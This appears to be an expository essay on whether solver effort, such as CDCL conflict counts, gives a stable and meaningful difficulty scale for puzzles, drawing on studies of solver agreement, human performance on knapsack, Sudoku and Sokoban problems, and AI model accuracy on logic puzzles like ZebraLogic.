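Each of these definitions requires a choice of machine, proof system or program before it gives a usable number, so having to choose a solver seems less like a flaw. Engineers measure the hardness of steel by pressing a standard tip into it with a standard force, and a different tip would give different numbers. The numbers are still useful because the convention is public and they predict how the steel will behave when other things press on it.

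Something similar is true of general-purpose solvers. Every exponential lower bound for resolution applies to all plain CDCL solvers, past and future, and to the older solvers that guess and backtrack without learning. So a formula that is hard for one of these solvers because it has no short resolution proof is hard for all of them. Mikša and Nordström also cite two theorems from 2011 that researchers usually take to mean that CDCL can exploit the full power of resolution.

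Some AI models may have similar limits. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Tseitin formulas are difficult for both SAT solvers and language models because the contradiction comes from all the clauses together and can't be seen in any single one. Verma's results on such formulas were mixed, so this may not be true of every AI model.

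The defence of a fixed solver holds when all of the following are true:

1. The instances belong to one task in one encoding, and the claim is only that some are harder than others.
2. The people or AI models under test solve these instances by the same kind of search as the solver, with guesses, consequences and dead ends.
3. No argument from counting, parity or symmetry makes the search unnecessary, or the people and AI models under test can't find one.
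4. High effort comes from the lack of a short proof and not from a bad order of guesses.

The fourth condition makes sense only for UNSAT formulas. If a puzzle has a single solution, a tester can apply the condition to the UNSAT version, which forbids that solution.

A tester can look for violations of the third condition by running Gaussian elimination and a counting solver on the hardest instances. If either finishes in a second on an instance that takes the CDCL solver an hour, the hour reflects the limits of CDCL more than the difficulty of the puzzle. If both fail, the instance may still have a shortcut that neither program can use. Violations of the fourth condition are easier to find, since a tester can change the order of guesses and see whether the effort drops sharply.

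## Whether the measurement holds across solvers, encodings and years

Taking the median over many seeds removes most of the variation between runs. The third premise also requires the measurement to hold across solvers, encodings and years. This matters even to a tester who never plans to change solvers, because if another reasonable solver would rank the same puzzles differently, the difficulty levels depend on an arbitrary choice.

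### Stable values and a stable order

Suppose a solver needs 100, 1,000 and 10,000 conflicts for three puzzles, and a newer solver needs 10, 100 and 1,000. The order is the same, so a tester who labels the puzzles easy, medium and hard by rank gets the same labels from both solvers. But a tester who calls every puzzle above 500 conflicts hard gets two hard puzzles from the old solver and one from the new one.

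A stable order is enough for sorting a single set of puzzles. A benchmark that adds puzzles later, or converts old scores into new ones, needs stable values or at least a known conversion. Here the conversion is to divide by ten. If the new solver had needed 10, 900 and 20 conflicts, no conversion would work. Verma's experiment had a stable order without stable values. At the larger sizes, the same family was harder for all six solvers, but how much harder depended on the solver.

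### Agreement between solvers

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two solvers put the instances in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Xu, Hutter and colleagues, in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, calculated it from running times in the 2011 SAT Competition. The table gives the range of the solvers' average correlations with the other solvers in their category.

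| Category | Number of solvers | Average correlation with the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application (mostly industrial formulas) | 18 | 0.80 to 0.89 |
| Crafted (puzzles and other designed formulas) | 15 | 0.39 to 0.74 |
| Random | 9 | 0.23 to 0.71 |

As a rough guide, if the logarithms of the running times follow a bell curve and two solvers have a correlation of 0.85, the harder of two instances for one solver is also the harder for the other about five times out of six. With a correlation of 0.4, this happens less than two times out of three.

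The high agreement between solvers on application formulas is weaker evidence than it looks. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the dominance of solvers built like MiniSat, and similar solvers can be expected to agree. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that many entries were still based on MiniSat nine years later. Logic puzzles are also closer to the crafted category, where the solvers agreed less. Sol, a solver in that category, came only 11th of 24 in the competition, but SATzilla would have solved 8.1% fewer instances without it.

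In the random category, two versions of a solver called March correlate with each other at 0.9974, but each has an average correlation of only 0.23 with all eight other solvers. Without the other March version, that average falls to about 0.12, which is hardly better than chance. Most of the remaining seven solvers use local search, which can't prove that a formula is UNSAT, so they run out of time on every UNSAT formula, including those that March finishes quickly. Another solver, MPhaseSAT_M, agreed very strongly with March on UNSAT formulas and with the local search solvers on satisfiable ones. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from ranking both kinds of formula in one list.

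Results for quantified formulas, which add "for all" and "there exists" to SAT, also vary with the type of input. *The QBF Gallery 2023* (2026) reports that solvers agreed less on formulas in clause form than on other formulas. *The QBF Gallery 2026* (2026) found moderate variation between solvers on formulas in clause form.

There is less direct evidence on whether different kinds of solver agree, but the results for the diagram-building solver CUDD and the counting solver Sat4j show that they can differ sharply. Dang (2022), in *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results*, argues that the usual ranking in the MiniZinc Challenge, an annual contest for constraint solvers, doesn't reflect how useful a solver can be in combination with others. A solver with a poor average can only be useful in combination if it does well on problems that are hard for the others.

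### Symmetry breaking and preprocessing

The pigeonhole formula shows how much the encoding can matter. A CDCL solver's effort on it grows exponentially with the number of holes, but adding a few clauses lets the solver reach a contradiction without a single guess. For 11 pigeons and ten holes, the added clauses put pigeon 1 in hole 1, pigeon 2 in hole 2 and so on up to pigeon 10. Unit propagation then rules out every hole for pigeon 11. This technique, called symmetry breaking, can't make a satisfiable formula UNSAT, because the holes are interchangeable and any arrangement that did fit all 11 pigeons could be renumbered to match the added clauses.

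Preprocessing, which simplifies a formula before the search, can also change which formulas a solver finishes, and its effect varies by solver. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested several of Donald Knuth's solvers on 200 formulas with a limit of 15 minutes per formula. On a 2019 computer, his plain guess-and-backtrack solver solved 4 formulas without preprocessing and 45 with it. His CDCL solver went from 98 to 104, and a third solver, which looks ahead before each guess, dropped from 20 to 15.

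Bounded variable addition, which introduces new variables as abbreviations for repeated patterns, has even more uneven effects. On some formulas it can cut the number of clauses by a factor of ten and the solving time by orders of magnitude. On others it does little, so switching it on changes both the measured effort and how the formulas rank by effort. The gain also depends strongly on the order in which a formula lists its variables and clauses.

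Splitting a formula into pieces has a similar effect. Cube-and-conquer fixes a few variables in every possible way and solves each resulting formula separately. *Cubing for Tuning* (2025) reports times for a formula that encodes whether two multiplier circuits are equivalent. The solver Kissat took 5,279 seconds, the parallel solver Painless 1,088, cube-and-conquer 242, and cube-and-conquer with a strategy learned for this formula 139. Some of the speedup comes from running in parallel, so the amounts of work differ by less than the times do.

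### Scrambled formulas

Changing how a formula is written can affect solver effort even if its logic and size stay the same. In *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, Biere and Heule (2019) reordered variables and clauses and swapped variables with their negations. They ran 7 solvers on 849 competition formulas, using the original and 19 scrambled versions of each.

Most kinds of scrambling made the solvers slightly worse. CaDiCaL solved 180 of the 350 formulas from 2017 in their original form and an average of 175 across the variants. This is probably because solvers tend to make their first guesses about variables in the order the formula lists them. People who write encodings usually choose a sensible order, and scrambling destroys it. But a mild reordering of the clauses helped one version of Glucose, which solved 181 formulas instead of 171. Biere and Heule point out that researchers often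 present a gain of that size as proof that a new technique works.

Scrambling the formulas hardly changed the ranking of the solvers. On the 2017 formulas, the same solver came first and the same one last under every variant. This is reassuring for competitions, but a difficulty scale ranks formulas, not solvers. A solver that solves 175 formulas both before and after scrambling may not solve the same 175 each time. The organisers of the 2003 competition noticed that the same solver could have completely different running times on a formula and its scrambled version.

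A tester who shuffles formulas because the solver doesn't accept a seed should shuffle all of them. Otherwise, some formulas will look easier only because their authors listed the variables in a helpful order. Well-known formulas may also look easier because developers have tuned their solvers to them. Biere and Heule suspect this happened with the 2016 application formulas, where all seven solvers did better on the originals than on the average shuffled variant.

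### Twenty years of solvers and hardware

The time leap experiment was mainly meant to compare progress in solvers with progress in hardware. It ran old solvers on a 2019 server and new solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor. Fichte and colleagues spent much of their effort finding software and hardware that still worked. The table shows how many of the 200 formulas each solver finished within 15 minutes.

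| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRASP (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers solved 77 to 106 formulas on the old computer, slightly more than the 71 to 93 that the old solvers solved on the new one. Each group solved 124 formulas in total, counting every formula that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have contributed at least as much as better hardware, though they warn that other solvers or formulas might give a different result.

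Counting conflicts removes most of the difference between the computers, but not the difference between the solvers. A tester would have had to record 127 of the 200 formulas as "above the cutoff" with GRASP on the old computer, but only five with MapleSat19 on the new one.

The order of the formulas by difficulty also depends on the solver. On the 2019 computer, the three old solvers together finished 124 formulas, but siege, the best of them, finished only 93. The other 31 were too hard for siege but within reach of GRASP or zChaff. The three new solvers agree better at this time limit, as together they finished only three more formulas than the best of them did alone, but the limit may have been too generous to separate them.

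Solver improvements don't affect all formulas equally either. *A Comprehensive Study of k-Portfolios of Recent SAT Solvers* notes that some methods help only on a narrow subset of instances. Froleyks and colleagues report that most of the gap between the top four solvers of 2020 and the rest came from satisfiable formulas, while results on unsatisfiable formulas were much closer. Developers had recently made progress on satisfiable formulas by adding local search. A tester who moves to a newer solver should therefore expect measured effort to change most on satisfiable puzzles.

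### Solvers that AI systems improve

AI systems now contribute to this progress. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe SATLUTION, a system in which language models plan and write changes to a solver's code. It started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and ran for 70 rounds. After each round, it checked the new solver's answers and timed it on the 2024 formulas. On the 2025 formulas, which SATLUTION hadn't used, its three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344. The top two human entries solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. The winner had solved 327 in the official competition, so different hardware alone accounted for seven formulas, about half the 13-formula gap between the winner and the best AI-written solver.

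Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Cube*, instead trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to choose the variables on which cube-and-conquer splits a formula. In five attempts per formula, the model solved 53 of 100 competition formulas at least once, compared with 46 before training. The best hand-designed rule also solved 53. Glucose couldn't solve 34 of the formulas in 24 hours, even though none had more than 600 variables.

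SATLUTION produces ordinary code, so a tester can freeze one of its solvers and use it like any other. But if a language model chooses the splits, the solver's effort also depends on that model, so it isn't a model-free measure of difficulty for a benchmark that tests the same model.

### Freezing the solver or updating it

A tester can keep one solver forever or switch to the best current one every few years. With a frozen solver, a puzzle that took 5,000 conflicts in 2026 will still take 5,000 in 2036, and puzzles added later go on the same scale. But the solver becomes less typical over time, and every newer solver may immediately finish some of the instances it finds hardest.

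The SAT Competition has used an old solver as a fixed standard. In 2020 the organisers dropped every newly submitted formula that MiniSat, whose best-known version dates from 2008, could solve in under ten minutes, which left 1,012 of 1,260. They call the ten-minute limit somewhat arbitrary, but an outdated solver was good enough for a rough filter. For puzzles meant for people or AI models, an old solver may even be better if newer ones are faster because of simplifications that nobody would carry out by hand.

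Freezing a solver also takes care. When Fichte and colleagues looked for solvers from around 2000, the source code of siege seemed to be lost, though its compiled versions still ran. BerkMin's compiled version no longer ran on a modern system because it relied on an old library. Some old solvers solved fewer formulas or crashed when recompiled for 64-bit machines, so the same source code doesn't guarantee the same measurements.

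Using the best current solver keeps the measurement representative, but a puzzle's measured difficulty can change when a better solver comes out. If the new solver needs only 500 conflicts on a puzzle that used to take 5,000, an AI model that solves it now gets credit for an easier puzzle, even though the model has not become any worse. To keep old and new results comparable, the tester has to run the new solver on all the old puzzles and recalculate every earlier score.

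### The TPTP ratings

The TPTP library, a collection of test problems for automated theorem provers that began in 1993, uses the second approach. Its maintainers run the available provers on the problems and recalculate the difficulty ratings with each new edition. They group problems of a similar logical type and, within each group, ignore any prover if another one solves all the same problems and more. A problem's rating is the share of the remaining provers that fail on it, from 0 if all succeed to 1 if all fail.

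Suppose four provers count toward a problem's rating and two of them fail to solve it, which gives a rating of 0.5. A fifth prover then counts too because it solves some problems no other prover can, but it fails on this one. The rating rises to 0.6, although the problem is the same and no prover has become worse. If the fifth prover had solved it, the rating would have dropped to 0.4. One remedy is to keep the lowest rating a problem has ever had, but then ratings can only fall.

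The ratings have changed a lot over time. TPTP's *Progress in ATP* lists 3,471 problems once rated 1 that provers later solved. Nine of them had been in the library since version 2 and remained unsolved until version 7. Among about 25,000 problems tracked from 2015 to 2023, 8,984 had a rating of 0 at the end, and a third of these had been rated harder in an earlier edition. Not all changes reflect progress. In one class, provers solved 23 fewer problems after an update, apparently because the provers had changed, and the losses disappeared two editions later.

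These ratings suit the library's purpose, which is to show developers what current provers can't do. Anyone using them to compare AI models over several years would need to record the edition of the ratings as well as the version of the solver. A model that solves half of the problems rated 0.8 in 2015 may differ considerably in ability from one that solves half of those rated 0.8 in 2023, so the comparison is fair only if both results use ratings from the same edition.

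## Solver effort and human performance

The fourth premise is that tasks requiring more solver effort are also harder for people and AI models. If they aren't, even a stable difficulty scale is of little use. Researchers have tested several versions of this premise on people, and the results depend mostly on which solver they used to measure effort.

### Knapsack problems and Sahni-k

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight knapsack problems, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The participants had two attempts at each problem and up to four minutes per attempt. They found the best set in 37% of attempts overall, with success rates from 3% on the hardest problem to 74% on the easiest.

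To explain this range, Murawski and Bossaerts looked at how much work different algorithms need for each problem. The simplest algorithm is the greedy rule, which takes items in order of value per kilogram and skips any that no longer fit. Sartaj Sahni's algorithm improves on this by putting a few items in the knapsack first and then using the greedy rule to fill the rest. It tries every possible starting set of a given size. A problem's Sahni-k is the size of the smallest starting set that leads to the best solution, so it is 0 if the greedy rule finds that solution on its own.

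As an invented example, take a limit of 12 kg and these four items:

| Item | Weight (kg) | Value | Value per kg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 12 | 2.40 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 2.25 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 2.00 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |

The greedy rule takes A and B, which are worth 21, and then has no room for C or D. Starting with any one item never gives a total above 21, because the rule adds A next, or B if the first item was A. Starting with B and C leaves 4 kg, which is too little for A but enough for D. These three items are worth 24, the most any allowed set can reach, so Sahni-k is 2.

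The algorithm's work grows quickly with k. With twelve items, there are 12 starting sets of one item, 66 of two and 495 of four. Sahni-k is therefore a rough measure of solver effort for one solver.

People's success fell as Sahni-k, the number of items, or the number of sets that fit within the limit rose. But success had no significant relation to the input size for dynamic programming, a standard method that fills in a table of the best value for every weight limit up to the real one. In the example, the table has 4 × 12 = 48 entries. Writing the weights in grams would increase this to 48,000, although a person would still face the same puzzle. Murawski and Bossaerts hadn't expected people to use dynamic programming, since even their first problem would require holding about 109 bits in memory.

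People's moves on the screen resembled Sahni's algorithm much more. They tended to start with the items with the most value per kilogram and then made swaps. On problems with a high Sahni-k, people who swapped several items at once did better. Most people rarely removed a wrong item they had added early, so their first full knapsack strongly influenced whether they succeeded, much as early guesses do for a backtracking solver.

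A tester who wants to predict how hard a task is for people is better served by a solver that starts with an obvious attempt and then repairs it. The number of repairs is likely to be more informative than the size of a table the solver fills in, because people wouldn't solve the task that way.

The evidence is weaker than the significance tests suggest. The tests account for differences between people but otherwise treat each attempt as an independent observation, even though there were only eight problems. A measure that fit those eight by chance would therefore look highly significant. An earlier study with 124 people also found that success fell as Sahni-k rose, but it used the same eight problems.

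The order of difficulty also depends on the scoring rule. When fewer people found a problem's best set, the average answer tended to be closer to it in value (r = 0.84). A benchmark that gives partial credit for nearly optimal answers could therefore rank these problems in almost the opposite order from one that accepts only the best set.

### Sahni-k compared with a general-purpose solver

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used the same eight problems in *Not so smart?* to test whether stimulants improve problem solving. They also recorded how many propagations MiniZinc, a widely used general-purpose solver, needed for each problem, so the study directly tests solver effort as a measure of difficulty.

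| Problem | Items | Sahni-k | MiniZinc propagations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 1,117 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 3,577 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 4,133 |
| 5 | 12 | 1 | 6,278 |
| 8 | 10 | 3 | 9,155 |
| 7 | 12 | 4 | 16,498 |
| 6 | 12 | 1 | 19,417 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 25,961 |

The two measures have a correlation of only 0.20. Problem 2 took MiniZinc the fewest propagations, but the greedy rule can solve it only once three items are in place. Problem 4 took almost four times as many propagations, yet the greedy rule solves it without any items placed first.

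The 40 participants solved about half of the problems, and their success again fell as Sahni-k rose. Bowman and colleagues report that success often had little simple correlation with propagations. Their best statistical model of success used Sahni-k and a measure of the work in dynamic programming, but not propagations.

One likely reason is that a general-purpose solver has to prove that no better set exists, and its count includes that work, while a person can submit an answer without proof. In the 2016 experiment, 31% of the people who found the best set on their first attempt missed it on their second, so many of them probably hadn't known that it was the best.

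This is still weak evidence against general-purpose solvers. With eight problems, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Participants were also on a stimulant in three of their four sessions, although the drugs didn't significantly change their chance of finding the best set.

### Accuracy near the threshold

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, looked for measures of difficulty that don't depend on any particular algorithm. They compared three tasks with yes-or-no answers, each done by a different group of about 20 people.

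| Task | Question | Size | Time limit | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-SAT | Can all the clauses be true together? | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% |
| Travelling salesman | Is there a route through all the cities within a given length? | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% |
| Knapsack | Can the items reach a given value within the weight limit? | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% |

The 3-SAT group saw each clause as a light bulb with three switches under it, with no logical notation. The participants had to decide whether some setting of the switches would turn on every bulb.

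In each task, half of the instances were close to the threshold between mostly solvable and mostly unsolvable instances, and the others were far from it on either side. For formulas with five variables, the threshold was 4.8 clauses per variable, or 24 clauses. The formulas far from it had 10 or 35 clauses.

People were less accurate near the threshold in all three tasks. For the knapsack problems, *Computational complexity of decisions* (Franco, 2021) reports 75% accuracy near the threshold and just over 90% on either side. *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* (Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski, 2024) found the same pattern when 20 people solved knapsack problems in a brain scanner.

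Franco calls this property typical-case complexity. It is high for instances near the threshold and low for the rest, so it can't rank two instances that are equally close to it. In the thesis, it explains only 21% of the variation in accuracy between knapsack problems.

A second measure, which Franco calls instance complexity (unrelated to Ko and colleagues' measure), gives each instance its own value. For a knapsack problem, it is

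|target value − highest possible value| / total value of all items

In the four-item example, the highest possible value is 24 and the items are worth 36 in total. If the question is whether the items can reach a value of 23, the measure is 1/36, or about 0.03. For a target of 12, it is 0.33. A target of 25 also gives 0.03, although that target can't be reached. Despite its name, the measure is low for hard instances, because their targets are close to the highest possible value.

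This distance explained 74% of the variation (R²) in average accuracy between travelling salesman instances and 47% between knapsack problems, but only 17% between formulas. For formulas, the distance is the number of clauses that must remain false under the best assignment, divided by the number of variables. The result is low partly because every satisfiable formula therefore scores zero, whether it has 10 clauses and many solutions or 24 clauses and one. People also made more mistakes on satisfiable formulas, so even the 17% may mostly reflect the difference between satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones.

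For solvable instances, the number of solutions is a useful alternative. More solutions went with higher accuracy in all three tasks.

The order of difficulty was different for time and accuracy. People spent the longest on the formulas with 35 clauses, probably because there was more to read, but were about as accurate on them as on those with 10. They made the most mistakes on the formulas with 24. A tester who uses human data to check a difficulty scale therefore has to decide first whether a hard task is one that takes people a long time or one they often get wrong.

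None of these measures is solver effort. Finding the highest possible value or counting the solutions requires running a solver, but the measures don't include how much work the solver does. Franco and colleagues did count propagations in Gecode, a constraint solver, but used the counts to choose a varied set of instances. Near the threshold, they chose half of the instances from above the median number of propagations and half from below. To explain accuracy, both the paper and the thesis use the structural measures, and the thesis also uses Sahni-k.

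The experiments therefore support only part of the fourth premise. Instances near the threshold tend to be harder for both solvers and people, so solver effort should separate them from instances far from it. But it may fail to rank the instances near the threshold, which are the ones a tester would choose for a hard benchmark.

The thesis also repeats the Sahni-k result with 18 different knapsack problems of six items each, which strengthens the case for the measure. People again succeeded less often as Sahni-k rose, and they took longer. The link with time disappeared once Franco accounted for closeness to the threshold, so Sahni-k may predict time largely because problems near the threshold tend to have higher Sahni-k values.

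### Sudoku

The most extensive human data are for Sudoku. Pelánek (2014), in *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles*, collected solving times for more than 1,700 puzzles from two websites. One website seems to attract mostly expert players, and its puzzles averaged 131 solvers and a solving time of 8 minutes. The other has a more general audience, and its puzzles averaged about 1,300 solvers and 23 minutes. The table shows how strongly various measures correlate with the mean solving time.

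| Measure | Expert site | General site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps in a backtracking search | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Number of digits given at the start | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Steps in simulated annealing (improving a full grid by random changes) | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Fixedness (how many cells keep their value when some rules are dropped) | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Dependency (how many cells a player can fill at each step) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
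| Refutation score (steps needed to rule out wrong digits) | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Refutation score and dependency | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| The same two and two specialised Sudoku ratings | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Backtracking effort predicted human performance less well than counting the digits printed in the grid. Pelánek found the same order of methods with other measures, such as rank correlation, so the result isn't just due to a few enormous counts distorting the correlations.

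The refutation score and dependency come from a program that imitates a human player. It uses two simple techniques. The first fills a cell if only one digit can go there, and the second fills a cell if it is the only place in its row, column or box for some digit. If neither works, the program tries a wrong digit in a cell and counts how many simple steps it takes to reach a contradiction. It repeats this for the cell's other wrong digits and adds up the counts.

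Suppose one cell could hold 3, 5 or 8, and the correct digit is 5. If ruling out 3 takes four steps and ruling out 8 takes nine, the cell scores 13. Another cell could hold 2 or 6, and ruling out the wrong digit takes five steps, so it scores 5. The program fills the second cell, which has the lower score, and goes back to the simple techniques. A puzzle's refutation score is the sum of these scores over the whole solution, averaged over 30 runs because the program makes some of its choices at random.

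Pelánek also checked whether the program fills in cells in a similar order to people. For most of the 15 puzzles he compared, the correlation between the two orders was between 0.85 and 0.95.

Dependency captures a kind of difficulty that involves no guessing. Many easy puzzles need only the two simple techniques, yet some of these take people more than twice as long as others. When a player can fill only two cells rather than ten, finding one may require searching the whole grid. Among these simple puzzles, the number of available cells over the first 25 steps had a correlation of 0.74 with solving time on the expert site and 0.80 on the general one.

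Conflict counts can't rank these puzzles, because a CDCL solver can carry out both simple techniques by unit propagation and so solves all of them with zero conflicts. This is only true if the encoding includes the 243 clauses that require each digit to appear somewhere in every row, column and box. Without them, the puzzle is logically the same, but the solver may have to guess at steps where a person would see the answer immediately.

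Pelánek's results don't show how well a CDCL solver with a good encoding would do, because the backtracking program was a much simpler solver. A CDCL solver would probably do better, since it applies the easy deductions before it guesses.

The figure of 0.95 comes from a weighted sum of four measures, not from the simulation alone. Two of the measures come from existing Sudoku programs with many hand-tuned details. Pelánek fitted the weights on half of the puzzles and tested them on the other half, so the figure isn't due to overfitting to the test puzzles. But a tester with a new kind of puzzle wouldn't have such programs, so the 0.74 and 0.88 from the simpler combination are a better guide to what is achievable.

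The difference between the two sites shows how much a correlation depends on the choice of puzzles. Pelánek attributes the higher figures on the general site mainly to its wider range of difficulty. If a set contains both trivial and very hard puzzles, even a crude measure can separate them. Comparing two measures on the same puzzles is therefore safer than comparing a correlation for Sudoku with one for knapsack problems.

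### Sokoban and chess

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small maze and pushes boxes onto target squares, one box at a time. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. For *Difficulty Rating of Sokoban Puzzle*, Jarušek and Pelánek put 35 puzzles online and recorded 785 hours of play. All the puzzles had four boxes and mazes of similar size, but the median time of successful attempts ranged from one minute to almost an hour. A simple brute-force program can quickly solve some of the small puzzles that take people this long.

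The number of positions that can arise in a puzzle roughly indicates how much work a program does to search all of them. This number had no significant correlation with the time people took (−0.11, or −0.07 for ranks). The length of the shortest solution had a somewhat stronger correlation (0.30, or 0.47 for ranks).

A much better measure was how easily the puzzle splits into two smaller ones. Jarušek and Pelánek divided the four boxes into two pairs and counted how many stretches of work on a single pair a solution needs, using the best division and the best solution. One puzzle had a count of 2, so a player could finish with one pair before touching the other, and the median time was about 3 minutes. Another puzzle looked similar but had a count of 7, and it took 54 minutes. Over all 35 puzzles, the count's correlation with human time was 0.63, or 0.82 when using ranks.

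They also simulated a player who moves through the positions partly at random and partly towards the goal. The player's average number of steps correlated with the time humans took at 0.76, and the rank correlation was 0.66. The 0.76 is probably too high, because they chose the strength of the pull towards the goal to fit the same 35 puzzles. The simulation also requires each position's distance from the goal, so a computer has to solve the puzzle first.

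The recorded moves help explain why the number of positions is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for people. On average, 74% of the positions were dead, meaning that the puzzle could no longer be solved from there, but people spent only about 15% of their time in them. They soon noticed the mistake and started again. A brute-force program that can't recognise dead positions searches them all, so a puzzle with many of them looks hard by its count even if people rarely reach them.

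A chess program can examine millions of positions, most of which follow from moves that no sensible player would consider. *Search-Based Estimation of Problem Difficulty for Humans* (Guid and Bratko, 2013) therefore estimates the difficulty of chess problems from "meaningful" search trees, which keep only the moves worth considering. A model of human moves won a 2025 competition to predict the difficulty of chess puzzles.

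### Which solvers predict human difficulty

The solvers that best predict human difficulty work roughly the way people do. They start with the obvious steps, look ahead only a little, and don't search parts of the puzzle that a person would dismiss at a glance. Exhaustive search predicts human difficulty poorly because people don't take most of the steps it takes.

But people don't just follow simple rules of thumb. Franco points out that someone who relied on the greedy rule in the yes-or-no knapsack task would never make a mistake on unsolvable instances, since the rule can't reach the target either. But people were about as accurate on these instances as on the others. They also searched longer on unsolvable instances when the target was only just out of reach. Franco and colleagues conclude that people rule out whole groups of possibilities by reasoning, without trying them one by one.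 A CDCL solver also does this when it propagates values and learns clauses, which is a reason to expect its effort to predict human difficulty better than that of a plain backtracking solver.

The fourth premise can therefore hold for people if the tester chooses the solver with people in mind. Pelánek's refutation score is a model-free form of solver effort, because a fixed program produces it by counting its own steps. However, someone has to write down the simple techniques for each new kind of puzzle. This was easy for Sudoku but is much harder for Nurikabe, a puzzle about dividing a grid into islands and water.

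When the techniques people use are unknown, dropping rules at random may work better than simulating human steps. To calculate fixedness, Pelánek removed 45 of the constraints that forbid two Sudoku cells from holding the same digit, checked which cells still had only one possible value, and repeated this many times. More cells kept their value in easy puzzles, probably because there were several ways to deduce it. In a preliminary test on 45 Nurikabe puzzles, this approach had a correlation of 0.9 with human difficulty, compared with 0.8 for a simulation of human steps.

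A tester who prefers an ordinary CDCL solver can make its effort more relevant to people by including the clauses behind the obvious deductions and counting conflicts instead of propagations. It also helps to time people on a large enough sample of the puzzles. With 35 puzzles, as in the Sokoban study, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7.

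## Evidence that AI models fail more often as solver effort rises

For a benchmark of AI models, the fourth premise has to hold for AI models as well as for people. Several studies have found that AI models get more answers wrong on problems that take a solver more work. One plausible reason is that many AI models now reason by writing out guesses and dead ends, much as a solver backtracks. But these problems are usually also bigger, and size alone could explain many of the failures.

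### Accuracy on ZebraLogic

The best-known evidence comes from ZebraLogic, the set of 1,000 house puzzles for which Lin and colleagues averaged Z3's conflicts over 32 runs. The puzzles have two to six houses and two to six attributes, such as name or drink, with 40 puzzles for each of the 25 sizes. The researchers made each puzzle by filling in a grid at random, listing true clues about it, and removing clues as long as a solver confirmed that only one solution remained.

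A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible grids before the clues are applied. This search space ranges from 4 for the smallest puzzles to about 10^17 for the largest. An AI model gets credit for a puzzle only if every cell is right.

Most of the AI models struggled once a puzzle averaged more than 20 conflicts or had a search space above ten million. The table gives some results by search space, which generally rises with the number of conflicts.

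| AI model | All puzzles | Below 10^3 | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^6 to 10^10 | Above 10^10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 81.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 32.6% | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Neither a larger AI model nor more attempts helped much with the hardest puzzles. Llama-3.1-405B has about 50 times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B and did far better on the easier puzzles, but neither model solved any of the largest ones. Lin and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 128 attempts at each puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any attempt was correct. This raised its overall score from 31.7% to 69.1%, but it solved only 7% of the largest puzzles.

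### Searching in text

The two AI models at the top of the table are reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Lin and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early version of o1, averaged about 5,350 tokens (words or parts of words) of hidden reasoning per puzzle, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4o wrote. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, it used about 400 tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, the total levelled off, possibly because o1-preview had reached the limit of what it could do. It also tended to write more on the puzzles it got wrong.

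Solver effort might predict how often AI models fail because a reasoning model, like a solver, guesses, hits dead ends (conflicts) and tries again. But the model has to write out each attempt, which gives it another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake at each conflict. It would solve 67% of puzzles with 20 conflicts (0.98^20) and 13% of those with 100. Real mistakes are unlikely to be this regular, but accuracy would fall with effort in any process where each attempt adds a chance of failure.

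*SMTrap* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested which of Z3's counters best predicts how much an AI model writes, keeping puzzle size fixed and prompt length similar. The table shows each counter's correlation with output length, averaged over GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Puzzle | Conflicts | Decisions | Propagations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudoku | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
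| House puzzles | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Conflicts are clearly the best of the three counters, so a tester who wants a solver count that is informative about AI models should probably record conflicts. The correlations may be weaker for single puzzles, because the researchers grouped the puzzles into 12 levels of each counter, which can average out much of the variation between puzzles. The correlations also relate each counter to the length of the answer, not to whether it was right.

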